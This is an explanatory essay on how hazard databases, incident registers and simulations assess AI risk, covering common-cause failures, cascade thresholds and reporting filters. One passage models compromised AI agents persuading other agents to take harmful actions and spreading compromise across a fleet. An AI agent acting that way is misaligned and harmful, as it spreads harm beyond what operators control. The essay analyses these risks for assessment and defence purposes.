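# Hazard databases and simulation in assessing AI risk

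## Hazard databases, simulations and dynamic complexity

AI risk assessment is the attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, to whom, and how likely that harm is. Much of this work relies on lists, kept by researchers and public bodies, of harms that AI might cause, harms it has already caused, and methods that attackers use. A smaller body of work uses simulations, in which AI systems, people and institutions (or computer stand-ins for them) respond to one another and researchers record what goes wrong. Which approach works better depends largely on how much AI harm comes from single faults that researchers can list, and how much comes from many actors reacting to each other.

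### Hazard and risk

The terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability come from the study of natural disasters. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a volcano or a faulty diagnostic program. Exposure refers to the people and things the hazard could reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, defines disaster risk as the likelihood of death, injury or damage in a given period, and attributes it to the interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

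Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) apply this scheme to AI in *AI-Related Risk*. One of their examples is the recommender system, the software that picks which videos, products or advertisements a person sees online. The hazard seems mild compared with that of an AI system that selects military targets. But exposure is enormous because the most popular platforms all use recommender systems, so any problem of privacy, addiction or manipulation applies on a massive scale. Users are vulnerable where the software exploits their weaknesses to sell them things. In a trial with forty volunteers, the same software would pose the same hazard but far less risk. Assessing risk therefore requires estimating exposure and vulnerability as well as listing hazards.

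### Three kinds of hazard database

"Hazard database" here means any structured record that people use to assess risk. There are three main kinds, and they hold quite different things.

A hazard catalogue is a classified list of harms that could occur. Disaster agencies have long kept such lists, and *The DRR glossary*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), points to 282 hazard profiles. The best-known AI counterpart, the MIT AI Risk Repository, covers more than 1,600 risks, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Each entry has a short description and a set of labels. For example, an entry for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice would be labelled as caused by the AI system rather than a human, unintended, and occurring in deployment rather than development.

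An incident register records and classifies harms and near misses that have occurred. The AI Incident Database held over 1,000 incidents in 2025, according to Grey and Segerie. One is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The entry gives the date, a short account of the event, the companies behind the system, the party harmed, and links to press reports.

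A technique library is a classified list of attack methods or software weaknesses. One example is MITRE ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains for computer security. Its entry for phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) gives the attacker's aim as gaining initial access to a network. It also lists variants such as malicious attachments and links, real groups that have used them, and ways to detect or block them.

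None of these catalogue entries contains a rate, or even a count. To turn a count of crashes into a probability, an analyst needs the number of miles, users or hours over which the crashes happened.

### Four kinds of simulation

Simulation means running a model or a staged setting in which the parts respond to one another over time. In an agent-based model, the modeller writes a rule for each of many actors, and a computer works out what they do together. Suppose a thousand simulated traders each sell when the price has dropped by 5%. One trader's sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next trader's rule, and the sales can continue until the price crashes, even though nobody wrote a rule for a crash.

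Simulations with LLM agents replace the written rules with large language models, which take a description of the situation as input and output an action. This allows richer behaviour, such as bargaining or lying. But the modeller no longer knows why an actor did what it did, and a different language model may behave differently.

People can also play the parts in a simulation themselves. The classic example is the Beer Distribution Game, a board game about a supply chain, which *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) uses to introduce its subject. The game has one product, and each player has exactly one customer and one supplier. Although players can learn the rules in fifteen minutes, they produce wild swings in production and stock, and their average costs are ten times the optimum.

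Live test ranges come closest to real conditions. A cyber range is an isolated computer network built for practising or measuring attack and defence. It uses real software and attack tools, but there are no real victims. This realism tends to limit the range's size, since nobody can build a copy of the whole internet.

All four differ from Monte Carlo propagation, which risk analysts also often call simulation. Suppose an analyst estimates yearly losses from phishing as

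L = n × p × d

where n is the number of attempts, p the share that succeed and d the damage from one success. The analyst is unsure of all three, so a computer draws a random value for each from a plausible range, multiplies them, and repeats this ten thousand times. The result is a spread of possible losses, and an honest account of how uncertainty in the inputs carries through to the answer. But nothing in the formula reacts to anything else. If the defender trains its staff and p falls, n stays where it was, whereas real attackers might send more messages or change their method. The analyst can tell the computer to draw n and p together, so that one rises when the other falls, but then the reaction is something the analyst had to know beforehand and put in. (Randomness is not the dividing line. Modellers routinely run agent-based models thousands of times with random starting points. The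 difference is whether the parts interact within a run.)

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

How useful a list of separate hazards is depends on the system. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory he set out in a 1984 book, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. Interactive complexity is high where parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a lot of it. An assembly line has little, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A tightly coupled system has little slack: the process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and nobody can swap in a substitute, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary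 from an American health agency, applies these criteria to medicine and concludes that many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

The two dimensions vary independently. A dam is tightly coupled but simple (Perrow's word is "linear"), so damage spreads when part of it fails, but people can understand what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow is concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The case his theory started from is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted in 1979.

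He counts four failures in that accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the four produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse. A good incident register from the year before could have listed three of the four failures separately, but it would not have shown how the failures could combine to cause the accident.

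Perrow calls this a system accident. He says that system accidents are rare, and that accidents in which a component fails are far more frequent and preventable, though his theory is often cited as a reason to dismiss record-keeping. Accidents in mining and manufacturing are mostly component failures. He does not count the Chernobyl explosion or the Bhopal gas leak as system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in both. His theory therefore supports keeping careful records for most accidents, but gives reason to doubt their value for a small class that includes some of the worst possible ones.

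High Reliability theorists disagree with this theory, arguing that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep even such systems safe. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan tested both views on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found the High Reliability view inadequate, but Perrow is not a neutral source because he is defending his own theory. The claim that an accident is inevitable is also hard to test, since a believer can attribute any number of decades without one to luck.

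### Detail and dynamic complexity

Perrow's dimensions describe how a system is built, while another distinction, from management research, concerns how it behaves over time. Scheduling an airline's flights and crews is hard because the number of possible schedules is enormous. Sterman calls this combinatorial complexity, and the management writer Peter Senge calls much the same thing detail complexity. Dynamic complexity is behaviour that comes from feedback, delay and adaptation, and it can arise with very few parts, as in the Beer Game. Databases are a tool for detail complexity. According to NYU Stern's *Notes from The Fifth Discipline*, Senge made a similar point about bookkeeping, that accounts give snapshots of a firm's condition without describing how that condition came about.

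*The Fifth Discipline* (Senge, 1990) describes a bather who turns up the heat in a shower, feels nothing for ten seconds, turns it up further, and is then scalded. Suppose the water runs at 15 °C, the bather wants 25 °C, and every five seconds the bather corrects the tap by the whole gap between the two. If the water responds at once, the first turn of the tap brings it to 25 °C. If the change takes ten seconds to arrive, the bather feels 15, 15, 25, 35, 35, 25, 15, 15 and so on, in a cycle that never settles. With the same delay, a bather who corrects by only half the gap overshoots to 27.5 °C but stays within a degree of the target after thirty-five seconds. Only the delay and the size of the correction differ between these cases, and nobody would think to enter either in a list of faults.

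O'Reilly's *Redesigning Your World of Showers*, from a textbook on business modelling, adds a neighbour to the shower example. Guests in two hotel rooms unknowingly share a supply of hot water, so when one takes more, the other gets less. In the two-minute run in O'Reilly's *Simulations of World of Showers B*, both guests aim for 25 °C and neither can hold it. The temperature swings from below 20 °C to almost 35 °C, and one shower runs hot while the other runs cold.

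Even a clever reader with complete records may not be able to work all this out unaided. Sterman reports a test in which graduate students at an elite business school saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and had to draw the level in the tub. The students had every fact they needed, and the task took only simple arithmetic, but their average performance was 46%. On this and related tasks, many people drew curves that violated the conservation of matter. Such errors are a reason to calculate, but only sometimes a reason to simulate. A few lines of algebra solve the single shower completely. Simulation is useful when there are too many actors, or the actors change too much, for the algebra to be workable.

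### Three claims

It is easy to run together three claims about hazard databases that need quite different evidence.

The strongest claim is that records suffice for assessing AI risk, without qualification. A fair test would freeze the databases on some date and compare them with the serious harms of the following years. The result would support the claim if analysts had used the entries to predict most of those harms, including those involving several systems at once, with roughly the right frequency and size. Finding a matching label afterwards proves little, because almost any harm will match something in a list of 1,600 risks. A single serious harm like Three Mile Island, where most of the contributing factors were on record but their combination was not, would refute the claim as stated, though it would not show how common such cases are. A catalogue can also list interactions, as PreventionWeb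 does with its entries for "cascading risk" and "compound risk", but it is hard to know beforehand which of the many possible combinations to include.

A more modest claim, and the strongest case for databases, is that records are enough for hazards that recur and that an analyst can treat one by one. If so, rates should stay fairly steady from year to year, and removing one cause should reduce the total harm by about the expected amount. Checking this requires accurate accident rates, and Perrow gives two reasons to worry about them. When investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had both and ran without trouble. In the American petrochemical industry, the industry's own safety statistics also left out the deaths of contract workers, who did the riskiest jobs.

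Harm that moves when someone tries to fix it would count against the modest claim. Sterman's examples include low-tar cigarettes, whose smokers took in more carcinogens because they smoked more and inhaled more deeply, and levees, which encouraged people to build on flood plains. The AI equivalent would be a filter that halves one kind of fraud while the fraudsters switch to another, so that one entry in the register shrinks without reducing total losses. Defenders of databases have to say which hazards are separable before the results come in, because if they respond to every such case by saying that the hazard was not separable after all, no evidence could count against them.

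The claim that simulation is required does not follow from the failure of the other two. Perrow's own remedy for the most dangerous systems is to abandon them, scale them back or redesign them with looser coupling, none of which requires a simulation. Zanotti and colleagues suggest releasing new AI systems to a limited number of users at first and monitoring them closely, although they concede that some risks may appear only once a whole society uses the system. To support the claim, advocates of simulation would need cases where a simulation correctly predicted a harm and where records, combined with an ordinary probability model, did not. They would also need to validate the simulation by checking its output against observations that nobody used to build it. Evidence that simpler methods did as well, or that the results varied widely with assumptions nobody can check, would weaken the claim.

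Perrow's account of Three Mile Island raises another difficulty for simulation. The designers had not conceived that pockets of steam could send misleading signals, or that the zirconium in the core could react with water, so a computer model they built would presumably have left out both. Games, LLM agents and live ranges partly avoid this problem because their participants can do things the designer never thought of, but the participants still cannot act through a connection that the designer left out of the setting. Sterman has a more modest aim than prediction. He wants simulations to teach managers how feedback and delay behave, much as flight simulators train pilots. A simulation can do that, or show that a bad outcome is possible, with much less validation than it would need to estimate how likely that outcome is.

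## Whether lists of hazards can capture interactions

The accident at Three Mile Island took four failures. In her MIT lecture slides *System Safety*, Nancy Leveson goes further than Perrow and describes accidents in which no component fails. She separates component failure accidents, in which one or more parts break, from component interaction accidents, in which the harm arises from how the parts affect one another. She links interaction accidents to complexity, tight coupling and software. A program does not wear out like a valve, but it can carry out an instruction that is wrong for the situation.

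Suppose two online booksellers each let a program set their prices. The first program charges 1% less than its rival. The second charges 25% more, because its seller has no copy in stock and would have to buy one from the first seller. Both rules are sensible, and both programs follow them perfectly. But each time the two programs update in turn, the price rises by about 24%, so a $20 book costs about $168 after ten rounds and nearly $12,000 after thirty. An inspector who tested either program alone would find no fault to record. Backup copies of the programs would not help, because they would follow the same rules. According to the trade magazine Control, this is why Leveson wants industry to stop relying on redundancy for safety.

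She proposes treating safety as a control problem instead. The blog post *System safety* (2018) quotes her book as saying that her accident model still covers broken components but shifts the emphasis from preventing failures to enforcing constraints on how the system behaves. For the booksellers, one constraint might be a maximum price, which would work whatever pushed the price up, including causes nobody had thought of. So her argument counts against lists of component failures more than against lists in general. A company could list the constraints its systems must obey and check that something enforces each one. STPA, her method of hazard analysis, helps engineers find these constraints.

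A second argument, from Leveson (2004) in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, poses a harder problem for lists. She says that system accidents often result from adaptation, as safety degrades over time. An organisation reaches a high-risk state through a series of small decisions, without anyone deciding to take that risk. For example, a software team might start by checking every change its AI agent makes. After three months without a serious error, it checks only one in ten, and later it lets the agent work on the payment system too. Each step looks reasonable given the record so far. A catalogue entry for "insufficient human oversight" applies to this team, but the entry was there from the start and does not show how far the team has drifted.

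### AI as a complex system

Several papers apply this reasoning to AI. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI systems and their surroundings have many properties of complex adaptive systems, including cascading effects that produce rare but extreme harm. Their examples include the connection between AI systems and critical infrastructure, and the training of AI models on synthetic data (data produced by other AI models), where an error in one model can pass into the next and grow.

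*Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* (Kondor, Hafez and colleagues, 2024) discusses a slower kind of feedback, between technological development, inequality and collective decisions. For instance, a technology might make some groups richer, and those groups might then have more say over which technology comes next. The paper calls for risk assessments that use models able to represent both short- and long-term feedback, and that involve more public participation.

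Work on structural risk makes a similar case. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) describes systemic risks that come from neither accidents nor malicious use, and that nobody can trace to individual actions. One example is a race to develop AI, in which each company might prefer to go slowly but fears being overtaken. It is hard to see how an incident register could record such a race, which has no date and no faulty product. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) locates structural risk in the rules and incentives that govern how people and organisations deal with one another. It notes that researchers favour simulation for thorough quantitative analysis of such systems, but it uses complexity as a theoretical lens instead.

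*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes this argument against regulation that sorts AI systems into categories such as "low", "high" or "unacceptable" risk. The paper accepts that such categories work reasonably well where cause and effect are stable. In a complex adaptive system, it argues, an intervention changes the system itself, so the harm may move or take a new form. Given this concession, both sides need evidence about whether cause and effect are stable enough in each use of AI, and calling a system "complex" does not provide it.

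The label also doesn't settle which method to use. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025), a later version of the paper by Kolt and his co-authors, recommends early and scalable intervention, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a timely response from regulators. A government could do all three without running a simulation. Kondor and colleagues do ask for models, and their argument challenges databases more directly.

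The best theoretical defence of lists is that the standard definition of risk is itself a list. *The Missing Variable* (2025) gives the definition that Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Here s is an accident scenario, f is its estimated likelihood and c is the harm that could follow. The definition allows a scenario to involve any number of systems, but the list of possible scenarios then becomes very long. A catalogue of 1,600 risks yields about 1.3 million possible pairs and 680 million possible triples, even ignoring the order of events. Almost all of these combinations will be irrelevant, but to discard them an analyst has to know which parts of the system affect which others, and a list of separate hazards does not include that information.

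Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, object that the 1981 definition assumes that the system is bounded and that analysts can trace the consequences and quantify the uncertainties. They sort risk assessment methods into three tiers by what the methods can handle. Tier 1 covers direct harm, such as a tsunami that damages several bridges. Tier 2 adds cascades, such as a power cut that stops water treatment and hospitals, where each disruption slows the recovery of the others. Tier 3 adds emergent behaviour and deep uncertainty about how the system works.

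A map of which services depend on which is a middle option between databases and simulations, and is easy to overlook when comparing the two. It can help trace much of a cascade, even if it doesn't model how anyone adapts, but it has to be specific to the system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that the same computer virus could shut down a power network and a gas network with quite different results, because gas would remain in the pipes.

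### Failures with a common cause

Simple arithmetic shows how much interaction can matter. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail on an ordinary day and about 20 on the worst day of the year. Fifty would fail on less than one day in a billion billion.

Now suppose that all the agents run on one underlying model, which breaks on one day in a hundred and otherwise works perfectly. Each agent still fails on 1% of days, and the company still averages about 3,650 failures a year, but they now come 1,000 at a time. Twenty employees who could each take over from one agent would cope with nearly every day in the first case, but here they could cover only 20 of the 1,000 failures on a bad day. A register that stores only the number of failures of each type would look the same in both cases.

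Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this result. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, and the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm across the worst few per cent of outcomes. For a very large fleet of agents that share a model, expected shortfall per agent approaches

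M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where M is the harm that a shared fault does to each agent, p is the probability of that fault, 1 − τ is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, and μ is the average harm from ordinary, independent failures. (The formula holds when p is no larger than 1 − τ.)

In their illustration, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15, and the worst 5% of outcomes count. Average harm is 0.18 per agent. But the shared fault occurs in three-fifths of the worst outcomes, so average harm across the worst outcomes is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 per agent. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Adding more agents does not lower the 0.75, because the formula does not include the number of agents. If there is no shared fault, good and bad luck cancel out across a large fleet, and even the worst outcomes are close to the average.

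### Cascades and thresholds

In the other piece of arithmetic, failures cause further failures. Let n be the average number of failures that each failure directly triggers. One initial failure leads to n more, those lead to n² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

provided that n is less than 1. The total is 1.4 when n is 0.3, 2.5 when n is 0.6, 10 when n is 0.9 and 20 when n is 0.95.

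Accurate early records can mislead if n, the average number of failures each failure directly triggers, rises as companies adopt more agents and connect them to one another. Suppose a register covers years in which n was 0.3. An analyst would correctly conclude that most failures don't spread. If the number of connections then triples and n rises to 0.9, the same initial fault does about seven times as much damage on average. The warning signs can also be easy to miss. If the number of triggered failures follows a Poisson distribution (a standard assumption for random counts), about 39% of initial failures trigger no others even at n = 0.95.

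Nagaraj and Lee use percolation theory to find the point at which a local problem can become a fleet-wide one. They place agents on a random network in which each agent has c links on average, and a compromise passes along any given link with probability q. A compromised agent therefore passes it on to about β = c × q others. In a very large fleet, when β is below 1, an outbreak dies out after affecting a tiny part of the fleet. When β is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of all agents, where

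S = 1 − e^(−βS)

In the equation, an agent escapes only if no affected agent passes the compromise to it through a link. The percolation threshold is β = 1.

In a fleet where agents have an average of eight links and one link in ten would transmit a compromise, β is 0.8 and outbreaks stay small. If the average rises to twelve links, β is 1.2, and a single compromise has about a 31% chance of causing a large outbreak, which would reach about the same share of the fleet. At β = 2, both figures are about 80%. The reliability of each agent and the chance that a given link transmits a compromise are the same in all three cases, so a list that describes agents and links one at a time would not change.

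This model has no clock. To describe how incidents bunch together over time, Nagaraj and Lee use a self-exciting process, the kind of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. Incidents arrive at a base rate, and each one temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. The increase fades, but over its lifetime it produces η extra incidents on average. In a fleet of identical agents the long-run rate is

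base rate / (1 − η)

which is the cascade formula again, with η in place of n. If the base rate is one incident a week, the long-run rate is two a week at η = 0.5 and ten at η = 0.9. Once η reaches 1 there is no stable rate, and incidents keep accelerating. Splitting the fleet into isolated blocks divides η by the number of blocks, so a fleet with η = 1.5 becomes stable when its operator splits it in two.

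In the paper's simulations, the rate of incidents matched the formula to within 1%, except close to the threshold. At η = 0.95, the estimates varied so much that the paper leaves them out of the error figure. Anyone estimating η from a real register would presumably have the same trouble, especially close to the threshold, where a good estimate would be most useful.

Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, and none of them describes a real fleet. They call calibration the central open problem. The results came from formulas, and the simulations only checked them, which matters for the dispute over methods. To get these results from a list of hazards, an analyst needs an estimate of how strongly the parts affect one another but, as with the single shower, not necessarily a simulation.

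### What a fuller register could show

Defenders of registers have a good reply to the common-cause example, which is that each entry can include the date and the components that the agent relied on. The two cases then look very different, because one shows a steady trickle of failures, while the other has a 63% chance of showing, within a hundred days, at least one day with a thousand failures that all involve the same model.

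Nagaraj and Lee themselves recommend a register of this sort. It would list the model, prompts, tools and credentials behind each agent, since two agents on different models are a safer pair than two otherwise identical agents on the same model. A manager could then see that a thousand agents depend on one model before that model fails, and could install each update on a few agents first so that a bad update does not reach the whole fleet at once.

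Waiting for evidence of a common cause works less well when the cause is rare. If a shared fault occurs once in ten years on average, a two-year register has an 82% chance of containing no sign of it. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about their own model. An operator may have seen at most one fleet-wide event in a fleet's history, so the model's most important number is the hardest to estimate.

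Even when a cluster of failures appears, its cause can be ambiguous. The agents may share a fault, one may have compromised the next, or they may all have reacted to each other's behaviour. Nagaraj and Lee argue that aggregate data cannot separate these explanations without strong assumptions, and that collecting more of it would not solve the problem. Changing who can communicate with whom would help. For example, an operator could cut the links between a random half of the agents and see whether failures among them still came in clusters. Neither a database nor a simulation could replace this experiment on the real system.

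A register of shared components would also miss a case in which every agent runs on a different model but the agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad. In one illustration, an agent takes on 10% of its peers' average harm in normal times and 60% during bad spells, which occur 3% of the time. Average harm is about 0.17, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is about 0.29, and adding agents does not remove the gap. Using a variety of models, the usual remedy for a common cause, does not help here. However, the result depends on agents becoming more deferential under stress, which reportedly no experiment has yet tested.

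### What a model can leave out

Simulation has a matching weakness, because it misses any connection that its builder left out. Nagaraj and Lee change their conclusions partway through their monograph for this reason. In their first model of a fleet, a compromise spreads only through technical links such as shared credentials, so dividing the network into isolated blocks is an effective defence. At β = 2, four blocks limit an outbreak that starts in one place to 20% of the fleet instead of 80%.

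They then let agents send each other messages, so that a compromised agent can persuade others to take a harmful action. If messages still cross between the blocks, and each compromised agent persuades more than one other on average, the 20% limit disappears. Persuasion can also make a safe network unsafe. A fleet with β = 0.8 through technical links is below the threshold, but if persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. (This assumes that an agent which has been talked into something goes on to spread the compromise by both routes. If it spreads only the message, the fleet stays below the threshold.)

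Running the first model more times would not have changed its answer. The authors corrected the model because they knew about the missing channel. A modeller who did not know about it could have learned of it from a catalogue with an entry for agents that manipulate other agents. A list of separate hazards can therefore serve as a checklist for building the simulation, even if the list cannot show how the hazards interact.

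### Accidents with simple causes

Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, doubt that more sophisticated models would prevent many accidents. They argue that the causes of serious accidents are often not very deep. The Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, spread mainly because of flammable cladding, and similar fires had occurred in 1973, 1991, 2009 and 2015. Eleven people died in a 2005 fire at a prison at Schiphol Airport, mainly because the building lacked fire barriers that the rules required. In the Turkish Airlines crash of 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 355 people in total, the aircraft had a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure can make the whole system fail.

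Engineers had long-standing rules against each of these weaknesses. According to Ale and Slater, senior managers knew their organisations were breaking the rules and put short-term profit first. If decision-makers ignore a hazard as plain as flammable cladding, Ale and Slater see little reason to expect them to act on a subtle warning from a complicated model.

Ale and Slater have two further objections that apply directly to simulation. As a model becomes more realistic, it becomes as hard to understand as the system it represents, and its users may need a second, simpler model to explain it. And since real systems rarely fail, a faithful simulation will rarely fail either. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 simulated years will contain no disaster. Ale and Slater accept that a model can run much faster than real time and so reveal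 a rare failure before it happens, provided that somebody can still work out what caused it.

Their examples show that simple causes can produce terrible accidents, but not how often they do. The cases were chosen by working backwards from disasters, so they leave out the buildings and aircraft where somebody broke the same rule and nothing happened. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations. The cases are also compatible with Leveson's view. Flammable cladding explains how the fire spread, but a gradual drift under commercial pressure could explain why the cladding was there. Fire behaves much as it did in 1973, so an old list of fire hazards is still a good one, but a list of the ways AI agents affect one another could go out of date much faster.

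Ale and Slater also concede that engineers cannot understand a complex system by breaking it into components and making each one more reliable. In 2023 a single wrongly filed flight plan disrupted British airspace and affected flights around the world for days. Ale and Slater presume that the operator had done its safety studies properly and had almost certainly identified bad data as a hazard. It had a safety system to deal with such data, but the network as a whole still failed.

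Ale and Slater's AI example is a self-learning program that the Dutch tax office used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The office let the program choose its own indicators from a large set of personal data. The program associated fraud most strongly with single parents of colour on low incomes, and the office wrongly stopped payments to about 30,000 people. A consultant had warned that the program was unpredictable and advised the office to monitor it continuously, but the office ignored him. Ale and Slater think the office would have done better with a simple statistical analysis whose variables it controlled.

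## What hazard catalogues and incident registers record

To learn how often AI systems fail people the way the Dutch fraud program did, someone would probably start with a hazard database. The results depend heavily on how its maintainers collect and label entries.

### How four databases work

According to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the MIT AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted into 24 types such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and fraud. It includes any risk that appears in one of those frameworks, whether or not it has ever happened, so the size of the catalogue reflects how much people have written about AI risk rather than how much harm AI does.

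The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports of an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Human editors decide which reports qualify and group those about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, from 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors made 84% of the submissions, and most of these contributors passed on articles they happened to read.

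The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automates this work. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which is narrower than the meaning here. These totals can overstate the number of separate events, because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window and a follow-up story a month later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, three individual cases remained.

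*The Agent Incident Registry* is much smaller and more detailed. To build it, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including other registers, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has a link and a supporting quotation. One person settled the labels and a second checked them all. The fields cover how independently the agent acted, what triggered the event, what defences the source mentions, and whether the event harmed anyone or only showed that harm was possible. Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

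This registry does have labels for interactions. A record can be labelled "multi-agent system", and separate codes mark tampering with messages between agents and faults that spread to other agents or workflows. It is less clear how well the older registers cover interactions. Kumar and colleagues list the main fields of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and none of these fields concerns interaction. The text of an entry may still describe one, and the AI Incident Database has optional labels for causes of failure. Multi-agent risk is one of the 24 types in the MIT repository, but that label does not show which of the other risks could combine.

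Even the new codes do little to help an analyst estimate how far failures spread. To estimate β, the number of other agents that one compromised agent affects, the analyst needs to know how many agents a fault reached. The registry makes this harder because it gives a single deleted database and a campaign with thousands of victims one record each.

### Two studies of recorded incidents

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents of harm to children from three registers, with 86% coming from the OECD monitor. Two researchers independently labelled the harms and the main failure in each incident. In 779 cases (59%), the main failure was in how people designed, deployed or governed the product, and in 196 (15%) it was in the model's behaviour. Most of the rest were deliberate misuse. If these proportions are roughly right, testing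 a model on its own will miss most of the failures that harm children.

In one incident, at a Baltimore-area school, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues call the detector's error ordinary and attribute the severity to a procedure that didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before police responded. Yet they file the case under model reliability. Their rules allow only one failure per incident, the one closest to the harm, and would have kept only one of the four at Three Mile Island. Their totals therefore omit the combination of a false alarm and a hasty procedure.

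The labels are also somewhat unreliable. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two researchers' agreement about the main failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual standard for firm conclusions. The paper therefore presents its findings about failures as provisional.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared incident registers with the risks that companies disclose to investors. American securities law requires listed companies to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers merged three registers into a set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the incidents and filings with the MIT repository's 24 types of risk, and on a sample of 100 incidents its labels closely matched a human coder's (0.92 on a similar scale). For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and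 after the event.

In half of those incidents (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable news. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

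Companies failed to disclose the type of risk in 61% of system failures in 2016–19, but in only 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, the figure was 99% before 2024 and 96% since. The paper's explanation is that companies disclose a harm once someone can make them pay for it, and harms spread across a whole society rarely give any one person a legal claim. The study's data cover disclosures but not costs, so they cannot confirm this.

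This is fairly close to the test described earlier of whether records suffice, in which researchers freeze a list of hazards and compare it with later harms. Companies had listed the right type of risk beforehand in 45% of cases. But a general warning that a company's AI may make mistakes counts as a match for almost any mistake. Companies also write these filings to inform investors, so their omissions are weak evidence about the MIT catalogue.

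### Six filters between a harm and its entry

Both studies took their incidents from registers, so neither could measure how much harm the registers miss. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a public register. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

1. Detection. Somebody has to notice the harm. Each applicant sees only their own refusal.
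2. Attribution. Somebody has to recognise that an AI system caused it. An applicant may blame a strict bank manager.
3. Recording. Somebody has to write it down, and the record has to survive. The lender may replace the model and delete the old scores.
4. Disclosure. The record has to reach a person who will report it, and the lender has every reason to keep quiet.
5. Capture. The register has to pick up the report, which may be a short article in a local newspaper.
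6. Scope. The report has to fit the register's definition of an incident, and a pattern that built up over four years is an awkward fit for a definition based on events.

The chance of inclusion is the product of six probabilities, each measured among the harms that passed the previous filter. Suppose two kinds of harm are equally common, but one passes each filter 90% of the time and the other 45% of the time. Out of 10,000 harms of each kind, about 5,300 of the first (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) and 83 of the second enter the register. The pass rates differ only twofold at any one filter, but over six filters the difference grows to 2⁶, or 64. A reader of the register would therefore think the second kind of harm was 64 times rarer than the first.

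The gap could be larger or smaller, since nobody has measured all six probabilities for AI. Outside AI, there is a measurement of the capture filter for data breaches. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) identified 2,298 breaches from official filings with American states and found that 1,372 of them (60%) were missing from a well-known national database. Adding a federal list of healthcare breaches cut the number missing to 640. Companies had already detected, recorded and disclosed all of these breaches, so the figures don't include any lost at the other filters.

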